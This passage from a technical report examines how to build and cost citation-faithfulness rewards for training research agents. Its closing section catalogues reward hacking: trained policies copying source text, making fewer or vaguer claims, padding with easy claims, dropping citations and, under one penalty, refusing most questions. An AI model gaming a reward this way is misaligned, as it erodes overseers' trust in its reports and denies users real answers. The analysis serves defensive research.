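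Passage retrieval adds errors of its own, because the retriever may miss the passage that supports a claim. If it does so for 10 per cent of supported claims, a verifier that would otherwise accept 90 per cent of them will accept about 81 per cent. The gap between this acceptance rate and the false-pass rate determines how much of a real improvement reaches the reward. If the false-pass rate is 20 per cent, the gap shrinks from 70 to 61 percentage points.

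These misses are systematic because BM25 matches shared words. It can easily miss a page that says "the workforce shrank by a fifth" when the claim is "the company cut 20 per cent of its staff". A policy trained on such a reward could raise its score by copying the wording of its sources. A dense retriever is less likely to have this problem but may do worse on exact names and numbers, so running both and merging their lists is a precaution that takes little compute.

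The evidence for a claim may also be spread over several passages. A page might name the Leeds plant in a heading and give its headcount in a table thirty lines later, so the chunk with the headcount doesn't include the plant's name. Huang and colleagues found that a single passage rarely supports a research report's claim word for word. Adding the page title and the nearest heading to every chunk solves the simplest cases.

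Larger chunks help too. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), a study of hallucinations in research agents, uses chunks of 15 sentences. An embedding model, which works like a dense retriever, discards chunks below a similarity threshold, and a reranker picks the best five. A claim passes only if a single chunk supports it, so a claim that needs two chunks can still fail. Giving the verifier all five chunks in one prompt would avoid this.

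A missing passage can also cause a false pass if it contains a qualification that the claim leaves out. Retrieval by similarity makes this more likely, because it favours the sentence that resembles the claim over the one that limits it.

### How accuracy changes with length

Sending the whole page avoids these errors, but verifiers often do worse with more text. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) placed the correct evidence at different points, from beginning to end, in contexts of 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. For most models, average accuracy was lower at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens than at 2,000. Two Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000, and the accuracy of the larger one, Qwen3-32B, changed least with length.

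*AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), which describes a fact-checking competition entry, seems to suggest the opposite. The system puts up to 60,000 characters of sources (roughly 15,000 tokens) into a single call per claim, and the team credits this large context for most of its success over a baseline that retrieves individual sentences. The 14-billion-parameter model was also newer than those of many rivals, and the team says it may have seen slightly more of the test claims in training.

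The two results are compatible because the first study added irrelevant text to evidence the model already had, while the competition baseline could lose evidence by cutting sources into single sentences. Together with the *Peerify* result, they favour passages of several hundred tokens over single sentences or whole pages.

Training a verifier on long documents can reduce the loss. *SynClaimEval* (2025) trained verifiers on artificial claims with source documents cut to different lengths, and the verifiers improved as the limit rose to 16,000 tokens. On tests similar to the training data, training clearly improved a Llama model but made a Qwen model worse. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) extends a small entailment-style model to read entire documents, because a verifier with a short input limit never sees a decisive clause near the end of a contract or manual. To save time, the model can stop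 before its last layers, depending on the length of the document and the time available.

### Grouping claims

A report often cites the same page several times. If 36 citations point to 12 pages, having the verifier read each page once, along with all the claims that cite it, cuts the input from 288,000 to 96,000 tokens. The verifier returns one verdict per claim. QUEST also removes duplicate pairs of a fact and a URL before checking them, which saves calls when a report repeats a claim.

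Putting all 12 pages and the report into one long call saves nothing more, because the pages still total 96,000 tokens. The input would also be six times as long as the longest one in the context-length study, and the model would have to match each claim to its source. The one advantage is that the verifier can compare pages, but it makes more sense to put two pages together only for claims that cite both.

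Checking claims in batches is cheaper but can be less accurate. Han and colleagues give the verifier 20 claims at a time, with the two best passages for each. This used over 80 per cent fewer tokens and cost $0.95 per 1,000 claims, or about 3.4 cents for a report with 36 claims, with reported accuracies of 77.0 and 88.5 per cent. When Huang and colleagues checked ten claims at a time, DeepFact-Eval's false-pass rate nearly doubled, and the gap between its true-pass and false-pass rates fell from about 0.64 to 0.45. They describe this loss as minor, but it would be serious in a reward, because the same improvement in a report's support would move its score by only 70 per cent as much.

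Claims checked in the same batch can also affect each other's verdicts. A verifier that has just accepted nine claims may be more likely to accept the tenth. Developers can test for this by shuffling the claims and checking whether the verdicts change.

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to handle every step of the check. The model takes a question and a long answer, extracts the claims, groups those about the same person, place or other entity, and rates its confidence in each claim. If it is highly confident about every claim in a group, it gives the verdicts immediately. Otherwise, it runs a search for the group, writes a short memo of the results and uses the memo to judge the claims. The memo stays in its context, so the model can also use it to judge later claims. The model learned this procedure from 1,447 worked examples that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with access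 to the correct labels.

The 8-billion-parameter version used 3.14 searches per answer on average. Among the earlier methods, VeriFastScore used the fewest, at 15.62, and SAFE used 106.90. Zheng and colleagues count searches but not calls to language models, so this comparison doesn't give the total cost. They also removed one part of their method at a time and measured the effect on a test with human labels.

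| Version | Macro F1 | Unsupported claims accepted | Tokens per answer | Searches per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 74.05 | 35.87% | 2,474 | 4.10 |
| Without grouping | 71.82 | 39.41% | 4,821 | 6.35 |
| Without the confidence rule | 72.19 | 36.07% | 4,058 | 7.65 |
| Without reuse of memos | 72.41 | 40.29% | 4,260 | 5.72 |

Every part saved tokens and searches without lowering accuracy, unlike the batching in Huang and colleagues' test. Training may explain the difference, since *EAVer* was trained to judge claims in groups, while DeepFact-Eval used a general model. But a verifier that accepts over a third of unsupported claims is still too lenient to use as a reward.

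The confidence rule also doesn't suit a faithfulness reward, because it lets the verifier pass a claim from memory. The verifier's confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy. In another test, its final verdicts were right for 85.1 per cent of high-confidence claims, 67.3 per cent of medium-confidence claims and 80.4 per cent of low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium confidence often means the claim looks familiar to the verifier, which leads it to search vaguely. A report-writing reward could keep the grouping and the memos, have the model read pages from the tool log instead of searching, and require evidence for every claim.

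### One call without splitting the report

Chen, Asai and colleagues' method, Binary RAR, replaces the claim-by-claim check with one model call. Software retrieves eight 512-token chunks for the whole response, and Qwen3-32B checks the whole response against them for contradictions. Because the method doesn't split the response into claims, it also avoids splitting errors. With four copies of the verifier running on eight Nvidia H100 processors, it scored two to four times as many responses as the VeriScore reward did in the same time.

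The method saves compute by checking only for contradictions. A claim passes if none of the eight chunks contradicts it, even if none of them mentions it, so an invented statistic would get through unless a retrieved page gave a different one. Eight chunks are also few for a report with 36 citations to 12 pages, since at least four of the pages would have no chunk. The method may suit shorter answers, where eight chunks can cover most of the content, but a reward for checking a report's citations needs evidence from each cited page.

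### Time, caching and waiting

A reward that uses few tokens can still slow down training, since processors may sit idle until the scores arrive. *VeriFastScore* (2025) timed the original VeriScore at 21.4 seconds per response for finding evidence and 83.0 seconds for extracting and checking claims. Its own system took 13.5 seconds to retrieve evidence in larger pieces and 9.5 seconds to extract and verify claims together with one trained model. The paper reports a 6.6-fold speedup, although the average times give 4.5, perhaps because 6.6 is the average of the ratios for individual responses. The new system also cut API costs by 39 per cent.

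Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut VeriScore's running time to under five seconds per response without changing its basic method. They send the extraction requests for all sentences at once, then the verification requests for all claims at once, to a pool of servers running Llama 3.3 70B. They also run the searches in parallel. This reduces waiting time, but the models process about as many tokens as before, so developers need enough processors to handle so many requests at once. For their final evaluation, they used the original VeriScore, partly to show that the policy had not just adapted to the faster version.

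Some checks remain slow. Xie and colleagues report that QUEST's evaluators, which are scripts that grade answers against a tree of criteria, took about 4 minutes on average and up to 30 minutes. The paper gives no separate time for the citation check. To avoid holding up training, they score finished rollouts in a separate pool of workers and put the scored rollouts in a queue. The policy updates as soon as the queue holds enough for a batch, and rollouts that take longer to score go into later updates.

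The drawback of this arrangement is that some rollouts come from an older version of the policy than the one being updated. GRPO also can't calculate advantages until every rollout in a group has a score. If 2 per cent of evaluations are very slow and a group has eight rollouts, about 15 per cent of groups will have to wait for at least one. A time limit prevents long delays, but scoring timeouts as zero would teach the policy to cite less, because reports with many citations take longest to verify. The software can instead retry the check or drop the rollout from its group.

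Caching saves money by avoiding repeated work. QUEST, for example, caches pages in case the agent visits them again. Chen, Asai and colleagues collect up to ten web pages for each prompt before training and search only those pages during training, which they admit may miss some relevant information. The tool log is a better collection for a citation reward because it holds exactly what the agent retrieved.

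Many model servers can also save the verifier's work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins with the same text. If the verifier's prompt puts the instructions first, then the page, then the claim, the server processes each page once however many claims cite it. Each claim still gets its own call, which avoids the accuracy loss from batching. Rollouts for the same training prompt often visit the same pages, so they can share this work too. If reused text were billed at a tenth of the normal price, checking 36 claims against 12 full pages would cost as much as about 115,000 ordinary tokens. Checking passages would still cost a third as much, but passages differ from claim to claim, so the server can reuse little of its work on them.

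### Checking a sample of the claims

Developers can also check only some of the claims. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which covers citation checking in scientific papers, suggests that publishers with many papers to check give priority to citations that support central conclusions, numbers or choices of method. This suits editors, who want to find the most damaging errors. But if training used a fixed priority, the policy could learn which claims go unchecked and fabricate those.

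A random sample doesn't have that weakness if software draws it after the policy has finished writing. Each claim then has the same chance of being checked, and the sample's average is an unbiased estimate of the full score. The estimate is noisy, though. If sources support 27 of a report's 36 claims, the true score is 0.75. A score based on 12 random claims would typically be off by about 0.10, and one based on 24 would be off by about 0.05. Differences between reports in the same group are often no larger than these errors, so many comparisons would be wrong.

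These errors are at least random, so sampling is safer than using a verifier that takes little compute but has a consistent bias. Sampling can also check important claims more often without ignoring the rest. For example, software might check every claim that contains a number and a random third of the others, giving each sampled claim triple weight. But with passage retrieval, checking a report already takes little compute, and a training run that can handle 37,000 tokens per report gains little from reducing that to 12,000.

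### Small verifiers and second opinions

The last way to reduce compute is to use a smaller model. Distillation trains a small model to reproduce the judgments of a large one. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses it for VERITAS, a reward for search agents that give short answers. The verifier judges whether the agent's reasoning after a search makes proper use of the results. This isn't the same as checking claims in a report, but it is a similar comparison between a statement and a source.

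The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 24,000 of them and tested it on the other 3,000. The small model agreed with Claude on 89.9 per cent of the test examples, with a kappa of 0.797. One of the researchers also labelled 100 test examples by hand and agreed with the small model on 91 and with Claude on 85. With one annotator and 100 examples, this is weak evidence that the small model was better than Claude, but it suggests that distillation lost little accuracy.

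Agreement was less stable on other agents. Zhou and colleagues compared the small model with a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the outputs of several search agents. On one set of questions, the two agreed on 88 per cent of the judgments for Search-R1, the kind of agent that had supplied the training examples, but on 73 per cent for a version of Search-R1 trained with an extra reward for formatting. The second agent often went straight to its next search without discussing what it had found. The small model judged 34 per cent of that agent's reasoning faithful, and Claude 24 per cent. A policy's behaviour also changes during training, so developers should periodically send some of its newest outputs to the large model and retrain the small one if agreement drops.

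After Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Zhou and colleagues kept the labels it had produced, because relabelling the data with a newer Claude model and retraining would have been expensive. They first confirmed that the two models mostly agreed. A small verifier that developers run themselves at least stays the same for the whole training run.

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* uses a small entailment model to check each claim first, and the claim passes if its probability of entailment is above 0.99. A large language model judges the rest. This works only if the entailment model's most confident passes are nearly always right, because nothing reviews them. That may not hold in technical subjects. In *Peerify*, ready-made entailment models that read the three best passages scored a macro F1 below 0.24.

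The same arrangement can combine passages and full pages. The verifier first checks each claim against four passages, then checks any claim it rejects against the whole page. If it rejects 20 per cent of claims, the second check adds about 58,000 tokens to the first 37,000, for a total of about a third of the tokens needed to read every page in full. The second check can correct rejections caused by the retriever missing the supporting text. Claims that passed because the retriever left out a qualification don't reach the second check, so a random sample of accepted claims should go to it as well.

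Before choosing among these options, developers can run the cheap check and the full-page check on the same few hundred claims and have people label those where the results differ. Reading 200 pages of 8,000 tokens each costs $4.80 at the Sonnet price. Developers can then sort the differing results by kind of claim and position on the page to see whether the cheap check mainly misses tables, paraphrases or the ends of long documents.

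## Turning verdicts into a reward

The verifier labels each claim separately, so training with GRPO requires a formula that combines the labels into a single number for the report. Developers have published several such formulas, and the same report can score anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on which one they use.

For example, a report might make ten claims about the Leeds plant. Eight have a citation, each to a different source, but one of those citations uses an ID that is missing from the tool log. The other two have no citation. One gives a statistic that needs a source, and the other says that Leeds is in England.

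### Averaging over every claim

Shao and colleagues give each claim in DR Tulu two marks. The first, r, measures support. It is 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they support part of it and 0 if they don't support it. If the claim has no citation, a judge model decides whether it needs one, and r is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. The second mark, p, is 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't, and an uncited claim automatically gets 1. The paper calls r "recall" and p "precision", but this precision measures only relevance. A source can be relevant to a claim that it doesn't support. The formula combines the marks into a score for each claim:

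f = 2 × r × p / (r + p), or 0 if both marks are 0

| Claim | Citation | r | p | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Source fully supports the claim | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Source supports part of the claim | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 7 | Relevant source that doesn't support the claim | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | ID missing from the log | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | None, but the claim needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | None, and the claim doesn't need one | 1 | 1 | 1 |

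The claim scores add up to 6.67, so their mean is 0.667. Seven of the eight cited IDs exist in the log, a share of 0.875. The full reward is

citation reward = 0.6 × mean of f + 0.4 × share of cited IDs in the log

which comes to 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.875 = 0.75.

The relevance mark has almost no effect on this number. When r is 0, f is 0 whatever p is. When r is above 0, the source supports at least part of the claim, so it must be relevant, and p should be 1 unless the judge contradicts itself. The formula mainly raises the credit for partial support from 0.5 to 0.67.

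### Counting only the citations with a clear verdict

In QUEST, Xie and colleagues leave out claims without a citation and citations labelled unknown.

fact score = supported / (supported + unsupported)

A report with no citations scores 0. In the example, claims 1 to 5 are supported and claim 7 is unsupported. QUEST has no label for partial support, so suppose that the verifier labels claim 6 unsupported. The fact score is then 5/7 (0.71) if the verifier labels the claim with the missing source unknown, or 5/8 (0.63) if it labels that claim unsupported.

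### Checking claims against a web search

The model that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained doesn't search, so its answers have no citations to check. Their reward uses VeriScore's claim counts instead:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

T is the number of claims, and F is how many of them the search supports. B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are weights. The main model used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, and other versions set λ to 0.01 or 0.1. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

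Suppose the search supports claims 1 to 5 and claim 10. The first term is 6/11, or 0.55, and the total is 0.65 if the judge prefers the answer. If the search also supports claims 8 and 9, the first term rises to 8/11, or 0.73. Citations don't enter the formula, so a true claim with an invented source gets full credit.

The researchers add 1 to T to avoid dividing by zero, but this also slightly favours longer answers. An answer with five claims, all supported, scores 0.83, while one with thirty, all supported, scores 0.97.

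### All or nothing

Binary RAR (for "retrieval-augmented reward"), by Chen, Asai and colleagues, gives the whole response a reward of 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. A response can therefore earn 1 even when the documents don't support some of its claims. In one place, the paper calls a response correct only if the evidence supports all the information in it, but the formula and the verifier's prompt both test only for contradictions.

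The example report's score depends on claim 7. If its source gives a different figure and the verifier reads that passage, the report scores 0. If the source doesn't mention the figure, and nothing else in the retrieved text contradicts the report, it scores 1. A rule that required support for every claim would give 0 in both cases.

| Formula | Score for the example report |
|---|---|
| DR Tulu's citation reward | 0.75 |
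| QUEST's fact score, missing source unknown | 0.71 |
| QUEST's fact score, missing source unsupported | 0.63 |
| First term of the VeriScore-based reward | 0.55 |
| Binary RAR, no contradiction found | 1 |
| Binary RAR, contradiction found | 0 |
| Support required for every claim | 0 |

GRPO compares reports only within a group, so what matters is whether two formulas rank the reports the same way, not whether one gives higher scores. Suppose a second report has ten claims with ten valid citations, six of them fully supported and four partly supported. DR Tulu's formula gives it 0.92, above the first report's 0.75. QUEST's formula gives it 0.60, below the first report's score.

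A sentence with two facts deserves some credit if the source confirms one of them. But if the splitter has already separated the facts into atomic claims, partial support often means that a claim overstates its source. Giving such a claim two-thirds of full credit rewards overstatement, so zero or a small fraction is more suitable.

### Adding the rubric score

None of the citation formulas measures whether the report answers the question, so developers combine them with other rewards. DR Tulu's main reward is a rubric score:

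rubric score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

The judge marks each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. A criterion that describes a flaw can have a negative weight, which lowers the score if the report has the flaw. Suppose two good features have weights of 3 and 2, and a flaw has a weight of −1. A report that fully has the first feature, half has the second and contains the flaw scores (3 + 1 − 1) / 5 = 0.6.

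Shao and colleagues also add two small rewards for behaviour. The search reward is the number of searches divided by three, capped at 1. The format reward gives 0.5 for marking the final answer correctly, 0.3 for including at least one citation and 0.2 for making at least one search.

QUEST multiplies the fact score by the rubric score:

R = 0.75 × rubric + 0.25 × fact × rubric

This is the same as rubric × (0.75 + 0.25 × fact), so a report keeps between three-quarters and all of its rubric score, depending on its citations. Xie and colleagues chose this form so that good citations can't make up for failing the task. With a rubric score of 1, the example report gets a total of 0.93 if the missing source is counted as unknown and 0.91 if it is counted as unsupported. With a rubric score of 0, its total is 0 in both cases.

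For open-ended reports, the rubric score can take only five values. A judge marks the report and a reference report from 0 to 10 on each criterion. Software combines each report's marks into a weighted score, then divides the score of the report being judged by the sum of the two scores.

| Report's share of the combined score | Rubric score | Possible total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0.75 to 1 |
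| 0.475 to 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 to 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 0.5 | 0.38 to 0.5 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.19 to 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | 0 | 0 |

The ranges in the last column never overlap, so a report with perfect citations can at most equal a report one level higher whose citations are all unsupported. On open-ended tasks, citations can therefore change the ranking only among reports at the same level. On tasks with checkable answers, the rubric score can fall between levels, so better citations can sometimes outweigh a small rubric lead.

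As Xie and colleagues say, the levels make the reward less sensitive to small changes in the judge's scores, except at the boundaries between levels. If the reference scores 0.80, a report that scores 0.72 gets a rubric score of 0.5, while one that scores 0.73 gets 0.75. A 0.01 difference in the judge's scores may be mostly noise. When the researchers had two judge models rank the same three reports for each of 45 tasks, the rankings differed on 17 tasks, mostly where the reports had close scores.

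### What an unknown verdict costs

Leaving a claim out of an average has the same effect as giving it the average score of the others. In QUEST, an unknown verdict in a report that otherwise scores 0.71 counts as 0.71. An unknown verdict counts as 0.95 if 95 per cent of the report's other citations are supported, so unknown verdicts become more valuable as the policy improves. If every verdict is unknown, the formula gives 0/0, and the software needs a rule for that case.

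Giving unknown verdicts a fixed 0.5 would limit the problem, but the policy would still gain by replacing a claim that has a 30 per cent chance of support with one that the verifier can't judge. Counting them as 0 removes the gain and seems harsh only because the label covers several different situations:

- The page loaded, but it says nothing about the claim. The source doesn't support the claim, so 0 is correct.
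- The page no longer loads. The verifier can read the text in the tool log instead.
- The verifier timed out or returned something that the software couldn't read. The software should run the check again.

With these rules, few verdicts should stay unknown, and developers can count those that do as 0. If the verifier keeps failing on one report, dropping that report from its group is fairer than giving it a low score for a software fault.

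### Claims without a citation

The formulas also reward different things when the policy has a claim but no source for it. Claim 8, which has an invented ID, shows the options. The table assumes that the web search supports claim 8 only if the policy finds a real source for it.

| What the policy does with claim 8 | DR Tulu's citation reward | QUEST's fact score | First term of the VeriScore-based reward |
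|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the invented ID | 0.75 | 0.63 or 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Removes the ID and keeps the claim | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Deletes the claim | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Finds a source that supports it | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

DR Tulu's formula ranks the options sensibly. QUEST's formula gives the same score for deleting the claim as for removing only its citation, so it doesn't encourage the policy to delete the claim. The VeriScore-based formula gives no reward for removing an invented ID.

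DR Tulu's order depends on the judge that decides whether a claim needs a citation. If the judge wrongly exempts claim 8, the uncited claim scores 0.86, the same as if the policy had found a source. Developers should audit this decision along with the rest of the verifier, because a wrong exemption gives an invented claim full marks.

Multiplying QUEST's fact score by coverage, as Wan and colleagues do with their citation score, would fix its main weakness. Nine of the ten claims need a source, and eight have a citation. If the missing source counts as unsupported, the score is 5/8 × 8/9 = 5/9, which is the number of supported claims divided by the number that need support. Removing the invented ID leaves the score at 5/9, and deleting the claim raises it to 5/8. The ratio also handles unknown verdicts, because they stay in the denominator.

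### When another claim is worth writing

Finding a source for claim 8 earns only 0.02 more than deleting it under DR Tulu's formula, and 0.04 more under the other two. Any average has this weakness, because a new claim raises the expected average only if its chance of being supported is higher than the current average. In a report where 28 of 29 claims have support, the average is 0.966, so adding a useful claim with a 90 per cent chance of being supported would lower the expected average.

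The term λ × log(1 + F) in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward counteracts this by adding a bonus for each supported claim, with smaller bonuses as the number of supported claims grows. The table shows how likely a new claim must be to pass before it raises the expected reward for the report with 28 of 29 claims supported. The calculations use the natural logarithm.

| Formula | Chance of support needed |
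|---|---|
| F / T | 97% |
| F / (T + 1) | 93% |
| F / (T + 1), with λ = 0.01 | 92% |
| F / (T + 1), with λ = 0.1 | 84% |
| Support required for every claim | 100% |

Under an all-or-nothing rule, each extra claim can lose the reward but can't increase it, so something else must keep the report detailed, such as a rubric score or the penalty for moving too far from the original model. Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on that penalty. When they set it too low, the model learned to write very short answers. The next section covers this exploit.

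### Average or all-or-nothing with an imperfect verifier

Suppose a verifier accepts 90 per cent of supported claims and 20 per cent of unsupported ones, and its errors are independent. If the reward is the average of its verdicts, a report with 30 supported claims has an expected score of 0.90. If one of the 30 is unsupported, the expected score falls to 0.877. The difference is small, but the fully supported report still scores higher more often than not.

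If the report must pass all 30 checks, the perfect report passes only 0.9³⁰ = 4 per cent of the time, and the report with an unsupported claim passes 0.9 per cent of the time. In a group of eight perfect reports, all eight would score 0 about 71 per cent of the time, and the policy would then learn nothing from them.

If the verifier instead accepts 99 per cent of supported claims, the perfect report passes 74 per cent of the time and the flawed one 15 per cent. The all-or-nothing rule separates the two reports much more clearly than an average would.

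Binary RAR avoids multiplying claim-level errors because it makes a single judgment about the whole response. It also passes more responses than a rule that requires support, so fewer groups should consist entirely of failures. If half of the policy's responses pass, 99 per cent of groups of eight contain both passes and failures, compared with only 34 per cent if 5 per cent pass. Long research reports have more places for an error, so they will usually pass less often than short answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues had a similar problem when building training data for their imitation and preference baselines. They didn't use the binary reward to choose between responses because its scores of 0 and 1 made that inefficient.

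A binary score can also give a single wrong verdict a large effect on training. If seven of eight reports pass and one fails, GRPO gives each passing report an advantage of +0.38 and the failing one −2.65. If the failure is the verifier's mistake, that group's largest update pushes the policy away from a good report.

The researchers argue that a binary reward is less noisy than a continuous one and harder to exploit, because a change of style can't earn partial credit. They tested three alternatives:

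- Binary VeriScore gives 1 if at least half of the claims have support.
- Conflict-only VeriScore gives the share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict.
- The rating version has the verifier score the whole response from 0 to 10.

All three did worse than Binary RAR at preserving the quality of the model's general answers. The researchers conclude that Binary RAR works because it is binary and judges the response as a whole. The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete, because the experiments didn't test a reward that requires every claim to have support. Even Binary VeriScore would give full marks to the example report, where only six of ten claims are supported.

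Averaging over claims is safer for a long report with many citations, unless the verifier is extremely accurate. An all-or-nothing check for contradictions could be a useful second reward, especially for shorter answers.

### One reward per report or one per claim

In all four systems, the formula produces one reward for the whole answer, even though the verifier usually has a verdict for each claim. In QUEST, that reward can also cover several sessions, because the software starts a new session each time it compresses the agent's notes. Xie and colleagues train on each session separately, but every session from the same rollout gets the same advantage, whether the agent spent it finding the key source or repeating failed searches. The software counts each rollout once when computing the group's mean and standard deviation, so that rollouts with many sessions don't distort them.

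Systems also differ in how much weight each token gets. Chen, Asai and colleagues average over the tokens of each response first, so a token in a 1,000-token answer counts four times as much as one in a 4,000-token answer. Shao and colleagues pool the tokens of all responses, so every token has equal weight and longer reports have more influence on the update.

One unsupported claim barely changes a reward that averages the verdicts on a report's claims. If the verifier accepts 90 per cent of supported claims and 20 per cent of unsupported ones, replacing one supported claim with an unsupported one lowers the expected average of a 30-claim report by 0.023, while random verifier errors typically move it by about 0.055. The verdict on each claim is a much clearer signal of whether that claim is supported.

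Developers could use these verdicts directly by adding a term to the advantage of the tokens that make up each claim:

token advantage = report's advantage + β × (claim's verdict − average verdict in the group)

The verdict is 1 or 0, and β sets the strength of the extra term. DR Tulu's citation format would make this fairly easy, because the policy marks exactly which words each citation covers. In other systems, the splitter would have to record the sentence that each claim came from, since it often rewrites claims.

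Rewards for individual claims have drawbacks too. An unsupported claim may result from a bad search twenty steps earlier, but the extra term would apply only to the sentence in the report, so the policy might learn to leave such sentences out instead of searching better. It would also adapt faster to the verifier's systematic errors. None of the four papers tests a separate reward for each claim, so it is unclear whether faster learning would be worth these risks. A cautious first experiment would keep the reward for the whole report and give β a small value.

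### How group normalisation changes small differences

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the effect of a citation score depends on how much the rest of the reward varies. The table shows two invented groups of four reports under QUEST's formula.

| | Rubric scores | Fact scores | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.750, 0.731, 0.713, 0.694 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
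| Group 2 | 1.0, 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 | 0.6, 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.900, 0.750, 0.713, 0.500 | +1.29, +0.24, −0.02, −1.51 |

Both groups contain two reports with a rubric score of 0.75, one with a fact score of 1.0 and one with 0.8. Their rewards differ by 0.0375. After normalisation, the gap is 1.79 in group 1 and 0.26 in group 2, so the same difference in citations has about seven times as much influence when the rubric scores tie. In group 2, the report with the weakest citations gets the highest advantage.

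The citation reward's stated weight of 25 per cent is therefore a poor guide to its influence. Developers can measure that influence by logging how much of the variation within each group comes from each part of the reward. They can also calculate the advantages with and without the citation term and count how often the ranking changes.

Verifier errors add noise to near-tied groups even when the policy cites perfectly. If every claim in a group of eight 30-claim reports has support and the rubric scores tie, these errors spread the citation scores by about 0.055, so the policy keeps receiving large updates in random directions.

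Developers can skip dividing by the standard deviation, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues do, or add a larger constant to it than the tiny one in QUEST. With a constant of 0.05, advantages would shrink to about half their normal size in a group whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.055, and to 80 per cent in a group with a standard deviation of 0.2. Developers can choose the constant by scoring the same reports several times and measuring how much the total reward varies.

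## How models raise the score without becoming more faithful

The policy can learn ways of writing that reliably raise its score without making the report more faithful, which researchers call reward hacking. Random verifier errors, by contrast, push the policy in no particular direction. In the table, "documented" means that researchers saw the behaviour in a trained model, usually one that answered from supplied passages or from memory. "Plausible" means that the reward favours the behaviour but no training study has shown it.

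| Exploit | What invites it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copying source text | Copied sentences nearly always pass | Documented |
| Making fewer claims | An average ignores how much the report says | Documented |
| Padding with easy claims | Every supported claim counts equally | Documented |
| Vague wording | A vaguer claim is easier to support | Plausible, though general and empty statements are documented |
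| Several sources for one claim | The formula counts pairs, or the verifier reads the sources together | Plausible |
| Dropping citations | Uncited claims go unscored | Plausible |
| Wording that suits one verifier | The verifier's errors are systematic | Documented for ratings of whole answers, plausible for claim checks |
| Calling tools without using the results | The reward covers only format and the final answer | Documented for short answers |

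### Copying the source

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to answer questions from a few supplied passages, with the share of supported sentences as the reward. In a set of answers labelled by people, 12.2 per cent of the sentences that models had written themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9 per cent of copied ones. The reward therefore depends on how much a model copies:

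R = own + ρ × (copied − own)

Here "own" and "copied" are the support rates of the model's own sentences and of copied sentences, and ρ is the share of sentences that are copied. At the rates above, raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.7 increases the reward from 0.92 to 0.95, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

The table compares four ways of training Qwen3.5-9B on this reward: GRPO alone, GRPO with a penalty for drifting from the original model, GRPO with a penalty for copying, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. A vacuous sentence is one that the checker accepts given only the question, such as "The song was released" in an answer about a song.

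| Training | Reward | Match with reference answers | Words per answer | Words copied | Refusals | Vacuous sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO, drift penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO, copying penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% |
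| DPO, pairs with similar copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9% | 6.1% | 21.5% |

Every method raised the reward but made the model's answers match the reference answers less closely. The copying penalty reduced copying, but the model then declined to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions.

Shao and colleagues mention that a policy may copy retrieved text word for word to maximise citation precision. DR Tulu guards against this by adding new criteria during training. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 reads the question, the rollouts with their search results, and the existing criteria, then proposes up to five more. Some of these are negative criteria, which penalise a flaw found in the rollouts.

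The paper doesn't report copying rates with and without these criteria. The researchers tested negative criteria on a different flaw, Python code that appeared in some answers when they trained a model repeatedly on one request for a survey paper. When new criteria penalised the code, it became less common than in a run with one fixed criterion.

Negative criteria may work less well against copying. The judge that applies them isn't given the source text, so it may detect a clumsy patchwork of quotations but miss a smoothly copied paragraph. The software also deletes new criteria on which all rollouts score the same, so it would delete a criterion against copying if every rollout copied equally.

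Pham and colleagues instead changed the reward. Their method, Authored-Sentence Credit, gives a sentence credit only if it is not copied or vacuous and the passages support it. The method compares each sentence's credit with that of all the sentences in the group to calculate an advantage, which it applies to every token in the sentence. If four of a group's ten sentences earn full credit and six earn none, the four get +1.22 and the six get −0.82. Standard GRPO barely separates copied sentences from supported ones that the model wrote itself. Of the sentences it would have reinforced or discouraged in answers sampled before training, it would have reinforced 72.0 per cent of the copied ones and 75.5 per cent of the supported ones that the model wrote.

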